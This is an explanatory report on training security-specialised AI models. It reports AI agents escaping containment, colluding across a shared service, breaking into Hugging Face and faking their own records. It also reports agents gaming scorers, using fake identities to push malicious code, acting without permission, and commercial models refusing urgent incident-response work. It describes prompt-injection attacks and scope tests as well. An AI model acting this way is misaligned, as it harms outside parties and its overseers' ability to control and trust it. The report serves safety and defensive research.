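A small model often can't find the exact code in eight attempts, since CWE alone has 944 codes. Alam and colleagues therefore added a step to GRPO and called the result MinervaRL. When none of the eight attempts earns full marks, the software gives the right answer to a copy of the model and prompts it to write a short justification. The software discards any justification that is wrong, is too thin or mentions being given the answer. The model then trains on the rest by supervised fine-tuning, using prompts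 that contain the original question but not the answer.

This method can also help with tasks on which almost every attempt fails, but like demonstrations, it requires a known answer. In a validation test, the filter's final stage accepted 19% of the bad justifications, most of which showed that the model had seen the answer.

GRPO raised the average score across the four models and 12 benchmarks by 11.5 points, and MinervaRL raised it by 15.8. The table shows the gains in points separately for the four benchmarks that used the same kinds of task as the training and the eight that did not.

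| Starting model | Trained kinds of task: GRPO | MinervaRL | Other tasks: GRPO | MinervaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9 | 24.6 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.6 | 41.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.9 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.0 | 9.4 | 25.0 | 25.9 |

The Llama models improved a lot on the kinds of task they had practised and little on others. The Qwen models seem to show the opposite, but much of their gain on other tasks probably came from learning to give a usable answer, because they were base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. For example, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score on a multiple-choice security quiz from 50.1% to 85.8%, although the training included no multiple-choice questions and is unlikely to have taught it that many facts.

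Part of the gain on practised tasks also comes from learning the required answer format. The smaller Llama model scored 2.8 out of 100 on severity ratings before training and 56.5 after GRPO. Even a poor guess earns a fair score on that test, so the untrained model must usually have failed to produce a valid rating.

The results support the idea that reinforcement learning methods carry over to this kind of defensive work. On three of the four models, training with GRPO produced a higher average score than fine-tuning on attempts the grader had already accepted. The exception was the smaller Llama model, which scored 42.1 after GRPO and 44.0 after fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single training run.

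### Analysing malware and reports

Codes are the most clear-cut part of an analyst's job. In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test two harder parts. For malware analysis, they ran malicious programs in an isolated Windows system and asked 609 questions about the logs. For threat intelligence, they asked about published reports, including points the reports only implied. A question could have several right options, and a model had to select all of them and no others.

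The models answered 23–34% of the malware questions correctly. They answered 43–53% of the threat-intelligence questions correctly when they saw the reports as images, and 5 to 10 percentage points more when they got the text. These scores understate the models' ability because an answer counts as correct only if the model judges every option correctly. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time.

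Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, had a smaller advantage on these security questions than in programming and mathematics. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers had not trained the models to reason about security analysis. That would be evidence against skills carrying over from other fields, because the models had already received a good deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. But the questions may depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, in which case longer thinking would not help much, however the models were trained.

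*Minerva* gives a partial test, because one of its 12 benchmarks is the threat-intelligence half of CyberSOCEval. If a lack of relevant training was the problem, its models should have improved there. After GRPO, the two Qwen models gained 5.2 and 7.8 points, the smaller Llama model gained 2.6, and the larger one lost 1.8. The Qwen gains may again be partly a matter of format. The training questions were also short, whereas CyberSOCEval requires a model to draw conclusions from a whole report. So these results neither confirm nor rule out the explanation. (The untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 64.8, more than the best models in the original study, so the two studies probably set up or scored the test differently.)

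Deason and colleagues tested models that are now more than a year old. Newer general models may have closed some of the gap, given GPT-6 Astra's large gains on science and office tests, but those tests are too different from malware analysis to settle the question.

Log length is a practical obstacle to training small models on this work. The malware questions need up to 128,000 tokens of logs, or about 32,000 in shortened form. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) left these questions out because its models had trained on sequences of at most 8,000 tokens. Shortening the logs does not seem to reduce accuracy much, since the models in Deason and colleagues' experiments did equally well with filtered logs.

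### Detection and the rarity of attacks

Detection is difficult mainly because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, of which 10 belong to an attack. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones will produce about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts are real. The table shows how this result changes with the false-alarm rate.

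| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

Catching the last 1% of attacks would add only 0.1 true alerts a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would save analysts from reading 900 false ones. A grader for detection should therefore give false alarms heavy weight.

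A training set with the real proportions would teach the model almost nothing. A model that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time, and all the attempts in nearly every GRPO group would succeed. So the team has to include far more attacks than occur in practice. But this makes the detector look better than it is: on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless events, the same detector would raise 990 true alerts and one false one, so 99.9% of its alerts would be real. A model trained on this mixture will learn to raise an alarm on evidence much too weak for a real network.

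One way round this is to have the model give a probability instead of a verdict. A suitable reward is 1 − (p − outcome)², where p is the model's probability and the outcome is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. On average, this reward is highest when p matches how often similar cases are attacks. The team can then correct the probabilities for the rarity of real attacks and choose an alarm threshold using ordinary traffic from the network where the model will run.

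Confirming that a false-alarm rate is low takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%, a team must test about 300,000 harmless events without a single false alarm. Running a large language model on that many events would be expensive, and running it on every event a company records would usually be impractical.

Language models are probably more useful for triage, where they examine only the alerts raised by a detector that is cheaper to run. If a model kept 95% of the 9.9 true alerts and dismissed 99% of the 1,000 false ones, analysts would get about 9 true alerts and 10 false ones. To reach that accuracy, the model would have to use evidence the first detector had not used, such as what else happened on the same machine that day. It would also need reliable training labels. Staged attacks can supply these for true alerts, but somebody has to investigate a sample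 of the other alerts thoroughly to label them.

### Defending a network against an opponent

A network defender has to act on alerts as well as detect attacks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed the use of reinforcement learning in network defence up to 2023. They found five times as many applications in detection as in response, and no autonomous defence system in real use.

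Researchers trained their agents in simulators, and Australia's CybORG was among the most important. The defender and a simulated attacker take turns acting on a model of a company network. At each step, the defender sees some information about each machine, chooses an action, such as cleaning an infected machine or setting up a decoy, and then receives a reward based on the state of the network.

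These simulators were very simple. In CAGE 2, a public contest built on CybORG, the network had 13 computers and the defender had 158 possible actions, whereas a real defender can change almost any setting on any machine. The winning agent chose from 36 of the 158 actions, and its neural networks had about 21,000 parameters in total, compared with 8.2 million for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

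The reward is also hard to define. CSET gives the example of an agent that is told to keep malware off all systems and could succeed by turning them all off. A useful reward has to penalise every service outage, and someone has to decide how an hour without email compares with a stolen file.

The attacker's behaviour affects what the defender learns. In *SoK*, a review of research on reinforcement learning for security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a small version of the CAGE 2 network. One scripted attacker, B-line, heads straight for the most important server. Another, Meander, tries to take over the whole network on the way there. A perfect score is zero, and all other scores are negative.

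| Defender trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

A defender trained only against B-line, a scripted attacker, did very badly against Meander, another scripted attacker. A defender trained against both was less dependent on a particular opponent, but it did worse against each attacker than the defender that specialised in that one. Against a mix of the two, its lead over the B-line specialist was well within the margin of error. Two scripted attackers are probably too few to teach general defence.

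Even the order of turns affected the defender's score. A defender that had always moved first in training scored −17.2 in the same order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Real intruders do not take turns, so a defender trained this way could fail because of an attack's timing rather than the attacker's skill.

### Common mistakes in earlier research

McFadden and colleagues selected 66 papers from an initial 1,603. The 66 were published between 2018 and 2025 and were influential or had appeared at leading venues. They cover attack as well as defence, including 15 on intrusion detection, 15 on fooling detectors and seven on network defence. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. The percentages below include papers that had a pitfall only in part.

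| Pitfall | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No evidence that training had run until the agent's behaviour settled | 71.2% |
| Training settings missing or incomplete | 68.2% |
| Too little analysis of variation between training runs | 66.7% |
| Hidden information treated as if the agent could see it | 60.6% |
| Task not fully specified | 59.1% |
| Changing opponents or systems ignored | 54.5% |
| Gains possibly due to the agent's tools or information, not its training | 50.0% |
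| No good case for using reinforcement learning over simpler methods | 43.9% |
| Environment too simple | 40.9% |
| Task modelled incorrectly | 34.9% |
| Assumptions that would not hold in real use | 28.8% |

McFadden and colleagues ran three case studies to show that these problems matter. In one of them, the network-defence experiment, changing a single training setting also made a large difference to the score.

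In one experiment, an agent edited the recorded behaviour of malicious programs until a detector classified them as harmless. Choosing edits at random also worked well, so much of the agent's apparent success came from the list of available edits. Reporting only the trained agent's score would have made all of that success look like a result of learning.

The remaining case study was about finding flaws in websites. Many sites sanitise what users type by removing characters that could form part of an attack. An agent trained on sites with and without this protection found 88.5% of the flaws on unprotected test sites and 41.1% on protected ones. An agent trained only on unprotected sites found 88.7% and 29.8% respectively, so testing on unprotected sites alone would have hidden the difference between the two agents. In a separate experiment, the researchers corrected an agent's view of its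 task so that different attacks no longer looked identical to it. The share of flaws found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, although the margins of error overlap.

The agents in these case studies were much smaller than language models, so McFadden and colleagues could train most of them 20 times. They recommend at least five runs, but few language-model experiments include that many. Surge AI's coding experiment and *Minerva*, for example, relied on single runs. A team that can't do five full runs could repeat a smaller version of the experiment to measure how much the results vary.

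### Agents that read hostile web pages

AI agents also need defending. An agent that reads web pages for a user may come across text that someone has planted to take control of it, such as an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection. It works because the agent receives the user's request and the page's contents as text in the same stream, and may follow the planted instruction instead of the user's request.

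Training an agent to resist prompt injection can use objective checks. The designer gives the agent an ordinary task, such as comparing the prices of two printers, and plants an instruction in one of the pages. Because the designer knows the instruction, a program can check whether the agent followed it by inspecting a simulated mail server or a dummy file. Another program checks the price comparison. The agent earns the reward only if it ignored the instruction and compared the prices correctly.

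If training doesn't check that the model completes the user's task, the model could learn to ignore web pages altogether. Some training pages should contain instructions that the user wants the model to follow, such as the steps for installing a program. Otherwise it may learn to reject every instruction on a page. Attacks will be rare in real use, so even a low rate of unnecessary refusals would affect far more users than the attacks do.

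Training an agent on a fixed collection of planted instructions would teach it to recognise their wording, much as the network defender learned to beat B-line. A second model can write new instructions and earn a reward whenever the agent obeys one. The two then improve against each other, but the agent still learns only about attacks that the second model can invent.

Training will not stop every attack, so it also matters what a hijacked agent can do. At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Michael Dalton of OpenAI said that attacking agents are limited by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can reach (reported in Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The same limits apply to a hijacked agent. If it can read web pages but has no way to send email, it can't email anyone's files, however badly its training has failed.

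### Does defence need training in attack?

Training for several of these tasks would benefit from a capable attacker, which could test patches, provide realistic intrusions for detectors to find, and give network defenders an opponent that changes its methods. CSET thought it unclear whether anyone could build good defensive agents without also building offensive ones.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders must build their own offensive AI agents to learn which flaws attackers will be able to exploit, and how. In their account, security has long depended on a shortage of skilled attackers, who found it worthwhile to tailor attacks only to valuable targets. AI agents remove that limit, even if they rarely succeed. If an attempt costs $2 and a successful attack brings in $1,000, an attacker profits at any success rate above 0.2%. Refusal training and filters won't prevent this, because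 attackers can run open models and remove the safeguards.

One proposal is to keep offensive agents in closely monitored cyber ranges and pass on only their findings. An agent would break into a copy of a system, and its record of the attack would become a suggested patch, a test to check that the flaw has not returned, or training material for a separate model. That model would specialise in detection, diagnosis and repair, and could be released safely.

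This proposal avoids the question of whether practice at attacking makes a model better at defending, which nobody has answered well. The limited evidence suggests that the skills are partly separate. In BountyBench, o4-mini had the lowest exploitation score of the eight agents but tied for the highest patching score, though differences in harness may explain some of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had extra training on exploits, did worse than the general model on a test of finding and reporting flaws. A team could answer the question for patching by training one copy of a model on exploits and another on patches, then testing how well both patch new projects.

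Offensive agents could help train defensive ones by supplying attacks and tests, even if their own skill doesn't transfer to defence. Better attacks would directly improve the grading of patches and the training of network defenders. They would help little with labelling threat reports, where public databases already provide the answers, or with learning what harmless activity looks like.

A model trained only on defensive material may not be safe to release, because a model that can diagnose a flaw well enough to repair it knows much of what an attacker needs. Alam and colleagues avoided training on exploits but warn that their models' exploitation skills may improve anyway. In their results, MinervaRL raised the larger Llama model's score on a test of exploitation, but plain GRPO lowered it from 10.9 to zero, possibly because the model no longer gave usable answers.

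A stronger objection is that offensive skill may spread faster than patches reach the people who need them. If customers take up to 60 days to install a patch, and attackers need 30 days to work out from it how to exploit the flaw, the slowest customers are exposed for 30 days. If AI agents cut the attackers' work to one day, that exposure rises to 59 days. Finding the flaw and writing the patch faster doesn't shorten the exposure, because customers and attackers both start when the patch comes out.

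Zhuo and colleagues expect offensive agents to help defenders patch faster, but they don't discuss delays in installing patches. They also expect attackers to turn to neglected software, such as embedded devices and small web services that hardly anyone maintains. This makes the problem look worse, because those systems are the least likely to get a patch at all.

At Black Hat, Dalton said the industry should aim to make improvements in models "more additive to defense than offense". If that proves impossible, he argued, every improvement will favour the attacker. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he also recommended older measures, such as dividing networks into separate parts and giving each user and program as few privileges as possible. These limit the damage until a patch arrives.

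The objection is much weaker when the defender controls when fixes are installed. A company that finds a flaw before releasing its software does not have to wait for customers to install a fix, and one that runs a web service can fix the flaw for everyone at once. Offensive training is easiest to justify for these uses. When other people have to update the software, the value of the training depends on how quickly they do so and on whether the offensive agent and its exploits stay inside the range.

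## Keeping the training contained and within scope

Reward hacking can spoil training in any subject, but in security it can also harm other people. A model that learns to earn marks for wrong proofs only becomes worse at mathematics. Security training rewards a model for getting into systems that are meant to keep it out. The computers that run the training are also meant to keep it out, as are any outside computers it can reach. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI points out that a model with advanced security skills could cause harm without any malicious user, during development as well as after release.

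### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It happened during evaluations, but OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning runs in May.

Those runs weren't security training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to get out through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

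In late June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks took control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic took the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed security evaluations on 7 July. A day later, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

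Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had a task that was impossible because nobody could exploit the program through the specified flaw.

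OpenAI's figures also support this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, but expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so submitting the flags would have worked. METR's account is well supported because it draws on the messages themselves and about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning, although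 METR used AI agents for much of the reading. If it is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

### How training can reward a break-in

OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. One task asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a way into the library's storage location, copied the library and earned the reward. Another task required a social media post to show a particular update time, which the agent could not set through the interface. The agent gained root access to the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Such probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the main model in the incident.

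We would expect that rise if the rewards caused the behaviour, but it could also occur if the model were simply getting better at finding weaknesses. METR's investigation did not cover the training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether misbehaviour in future incidents can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

GRPO makes the causal explanation plausible. The model learns nothing from an impossible task while every attempt fails, but if one attempt succeeds by cheating, the group has mixed results and the model learns from the cheat. The table shows the advantages for a group of 16 attempts at an impossible task, where 15 fail without cheating and one obtains the flag by breaking out.

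| Reward rule | Each honest failure | The break-out |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag earns 1 | −0.26 | +3.87 |
| A flag obtained out of scope earns 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving scope earns −1, an honest failure 0 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training on this task teaches the model to stay in scope under the third rule, whereas under the first it can only teach the model to break out.

The penalty works only if the grader detects the violation. If breaking out always produces the flag and the grader catches it with probability d, the average reward is (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d, which is positive whenever the grader catches fewer than half the cases. Training also reinforces the violations the grader misses, which could teach the model to hide them. The July agents had already done extensive research on falsifying their own records, and METR found small faked passages in about 7% of the records it evaluated. A programme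 should therefore keep at least one monitor whose verdicts never affect the reward, and use it to check whether the penalty is reducing violations or only making them harder to detect.

### What a training programme needs

Unsolvable tasks should be removed, but they are hard to tell apart from difficult ones. When ExploitGym was released, the models tested on it had together solved only 239 tasks. OpenAI's models have since produced correct answers for 700, so at least 461 tasks that might have looked unsolvable were solvable. Discarding every task that no model has solved would remove the difficult problems that a stronger model needs.

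A better rule is to require a known solution that works in the training environment, with its files, tools and network restrictions. That would have caught the spreadsheet and protein tasks in May. Tasks without a known solution can go into a separate set with tighter containment and a time limit, since agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. A small reward for reporting that a task can't be done would teach the model to give up on hard tasks, because GRPO would magnify that reward in a group with no successes.

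Isolation has to withstand a model that is being trained to attack systems. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that did. The company now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines (simulated computers separated from the real one), behind two independent layers of network controls, and it is restricting or replacing the services that agents can reach. However, Help Net Security reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the results to patch software and tighten its network. A training team should run the same kind of test with the strongest model available to it, and repeat it during training, because the model may become much better at escaping over the course of a run.

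Simple mistakes can also defeat isolation. Irregular, the testing company, ran CTF-style evaluations in which it told the models that they had no internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration error had in fact connected them, and the fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real site through a basic vulnerability, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Training the model to respect its scope would not have helped, because the site appeared to be in scope. Blocking network access would have prevented the attack, as would using a target name that internet standards reserve for testing, such as one ending in ".test".

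The scope has to cover everything an agent can access, including the internet. In a July evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and some systems they could not, but it included no rules for using the internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, according to Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests*. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

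The training programme also needs to keep agents separate. METR found that the group reached goals that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Separation is especially important with GRPO, which runs many copies of a model on the same task at once. In July, agents that shared a task formed teams. If that happened in training, the attempts in a group would no longer be independent, and comparing them would be a poor way to tell which approach worked. Each attempt should have its own login details and a read-only copy of the packages it needs, so that it can't leave anything for another attempt to find.

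Monitoring should cover the agents' reasoning as well as their network traffic, and the records should be stored where the agents can't alter them. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the model's reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The company already knew what to look for when it made that estimate.

An alert is of little use if nobody has to act on it, as the June alarm showed. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes false alarms disruptive. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of 20,000 agents would call for 20 pauses, so the rule is practical only for severe alerts.

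A programme should also plan for longer interruptions. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the incident. It paused training of its most powerful models again in late September after further incidents, and resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

A team that trains a model with 4 billion parameters on misconfigured Linux machines doesn't need all of this, because such a model is very unlikely to discover new flaws in virtual machine software. But it could attack a real website by mistake, as happened at Irregular, so even the smallest programme should block outside connections and check that the block works.

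### Testing whether a model stays in scope

After the incident, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. The model gets a difficult or impossible task and can reach a decoy service that it could exploit but that is outside its scope. The score is the share of runs in which the model leaves its scope. The results come from Help Net Security for GPT-6 Cyber, The Insider for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra for the two general models.

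| Model | Runs that left scope |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | about 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| GPT-6 Cyber, without safety instructions | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber, with safety instructions | 0% |

The improvement from Sol to Astra is too large to be luck, but the small differences at the bottom of the table mean much less. A rate of 0.07% would result from one violation in about 1,430 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. It is unclear why GPT-5.6-Cyber did so much better than Sol, the model it was trained from. The extra training may have taught it to stay within scope, or OpenAI may have changed the test or its instructions between September and November.

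In another test based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the harness and instructions it uses in its products. Any training programme can add clear instructions with almost no effort, but if the model earns rewards for ignoring them, the instructions will probably lose their effect as training goes on.

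Even a very low violation rate matters when a model makes many attempts. At 0.07%, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 attempts is about 50% (1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰). At the same rate, the roughly 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would include about 3,700 violations. Ordinary tasks should give a model less incentive to break the rules than the decoy does, so the real number would probably be lower, but containment still can't depend on the model complying.

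The test may also resemble what the model practised. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulated evaluation that mimicked the Hugging Face incident. If so, a low score on the honeypot test shows that the model learned what it practised, but is weaker evidence that it will respect other limits. Astra's record suggests that good behaviour doesn't always carry over. Socket describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software, created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting it. OpenAI's September revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

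A further worry is that models recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of runs and always behaves well when it does:

true rate = observed rate ÷ (1 − a)

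If GPT-6 Cyber recognised the honeypot test in 41.1% of runs, its true rate would be 0.12%, barely different from the measured 0.07%. If it recognised the test in 99% of runs, the true rate would be 7%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which is closer. The 41.1% figure comes from a different model and probably from different tests, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognising an evaluation doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The July agents knew they were being evaluated, and their reasoning shows they knew Hugging Face was out of scope, but they had no reason to think anyone was testing whether they would stay in scope. A model trained on a copy of the incident might well recognise such a test, so scores from before and after that training aren't fully comparable.

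The Insider reports that OpenAI is concerned about models recognising tests and tries to make its tests realistic. A training programme could do better by placing decoys in a random sample of its ordinary training tasks, which would give the model far fewer clues for distinguishing a scope test from its normal work. The programme should also report the violation rate separately for runs in which the model mentions being tested and runs in which it doesn't.

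### Who may use the model

A security-trained model is useful partly because it refuses fewer requests, so developers control who can use it instead. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) lists the conditions of access to OpenAI's Daybreak programme: identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal declarations. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added stricter identity requirements and more frequent checks when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

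Defenders complain that such limits hold them back while attackers can use open models with the safeguards removed. In the best-known example, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, which meant giving a model real attack commands and exploits. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the commercial models the company first tried blocked these requests. Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

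Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms defenders. The incident is strong evidence that safeguards can block legitimate work when it is most urgent, but weaker evidence about attackers, because the agents that broke in ran on OpenAI's own models with safeguards reduced for testing, and no criminal with an open model was involved. Hugging Face did not know this when it wrote its account, but it still said that its experience was no argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident.

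Tiered access addresses part of the complaint. In July, no leading developer offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards, according to a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. In August, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, which covers incident response. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Daybreak Blue closes the gap that affected Hugging Face.

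One user's experience suggests that the tier is useful and easy to enter. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a security hobbyist who runs the technology side of a robotics company, used Sol through Daybreak Blue. In two hours, Sol found a severe flaw that could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Justicz reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it. He says that he joined by uploading a photograph of his driving licence, and that OpenAI has since made the tier worse at finding vulnerabilities. Such a light check would not stop a determined criminal with a borrowed identity. Stricter checks would exclude more hobbyists like Justicz, and OpenAI says that only "thousands" of professionals take part now.

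A team that trains its own model faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It can give most analysts a model for finding and patching flaws, restrict the exploit-writing version to a few named people, and log how both are used.

### Publishing environments and weights

Publishing training environments lets other researchers check a programme's claims and repeat its experiments. Much of what outsiders know about security training comes from teams that published theirs, such as Xiaomi. Keeping environments secret would leave this research mostly to companies that sell the results.

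Published tasks can contaminate later models, though, and attackers can train on them. The incident revealed another drawback. METR found that the agents had drawn their ideas about the scorer from the published ExploitGym paper, and that the flags they reconstructed matched those the benchmark generates from its default seed, or starting value. A team can publish its environments and still protect its own training by using a secret seed and keeping some test tasks private.

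Releasing a model's weights (its parameters) is harder to reverse. A developer can close an account or tighten a safeguard on a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, check who uses them, or stop anyone from training the refusals away. But open weights allowed Hugging Face to finish its analysis without sending stolen credentials and attack data to another company. They also help defenders who don't qualify for programmes such as Daybreak, or who can't rely on keeping their access.

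The most useful test for a release is what it would add to existing open models. The small privilege-escalation model from the Linux experiment would add little for an attacker, because its more capable teacher is already open. A model that could reliably turn new patches into exploits would add a great deal. Digital Trends reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches and complete privilege-escalation attacks for 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches. If a model that capable had open weights, anyone could use it to attack systems whose owners are slow to update.

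A team that withholds its weights also has to protect them from theft. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Training on security tasks produces many checkpoints, and the later ones may be nearly as capable as the finished model, though often no one has yet tested them or trained them to stay in scope.

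## Running the experiment that would answer the question

Each experiment so far lacks a comparison. OpenAI's security-trained models have no counterpart that received the same amount of extra general training, and Xiaomi did not report how its code-trained model did on security tasks. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning on security, mathematics and instruction-following tasks together. Its scores on two threat-intelligence tests rose by 5.8 and 9.7 points, but any of the three kinds of task could be responsible. To separate the causes, a team has to give several copies of one model different training.

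### Five copies of one model

| Copy | Further training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | Baseline for the others |
| General | Reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and ordinary tool use | Measures capability transfer |
| Security | Reinforcement learning on offensive and defensive security tasks | Measures method transfer |
| Mixed | Reinforcement learning, half general and half security | Shows whether it is better to split a budget |
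| Imitation | Supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts at the security copy's tasks | Shows what reinforcement learning adds |

The four trained copies get equal computation, so dividing the general copy's gain by the security copy's gain gives the transfer ratio. The mixed copy gets only half as much of each kind of training, so it doesn't show whether the gains from the two add together. A sixth copy with the full amount of both would show that, but training it would take twice as much computation as training each of the four.

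"Equal computation" has to include everything that uses hardware. In Xiaomi's largest run, generating attempts took 43.8% of the computation, updating the model 43.5% and grading 12.7%. A team that matched only the updates would leave out more than half of the total, and the security copy would probably get more than its share because its attempts are slow.

The imitation copy should learn from the starting model's own successes. If a stronger model supplied the examples, the copy would also pick up that model's knowledge, and the comparison with reinforcement learning would be unfair.

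Both copies should also be trained with the same kind of reward. *Where and What to Reward?* varied the training tasks and the type of reward separately, and both affected some of the results. If a learned judge graded the general copy and a checking program graded the security copy, a difference between the copies might come from the type of reward rather than the security tasks.

The starting model should already follow instructions. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on programming improved an instruction-tuned model on most tests outside programming. A base model with the same training tended to answer in a rigid format that the other tests' graders could not read. The study also found that mathematics training often made models worse at programming, so a general copy trained only on mathematics would be unlikely to show transfer to security work.

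The starting model should also have had little security training. Xiaomi's open 9-billion-parameter model would be convenient, but about 11 billion of the 77 billion tokens in its fine-tuning data came from security tasks, so the experiment would measure what more practice adds after substantial security training. The original Qwen3.5-9B avoids this problem but solves Xiaomi's security tasks too rarely to learn much from them. Xiaomi could repeat its fine-tuning without the security data. Other teams could start from the original model and use easier versions of the tasks.

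### Ruling out other explanations

Before their training diverges, all five copies should go through the same short round of fine-tuning. It would teach them to use the harness, format their answers correctly and accept security requests, without showing them how to solve any security task. Without this round, some of the later gain will come from learning the format.

Training can change how often a model refuses, so the team should count refusals again after training. It should publish two scores for each copy, one that counts refusals as failures and one that leaves out every task that any copy refused. If a task were dropped only for the copy that refused it, the copies would be scored on different tasks.

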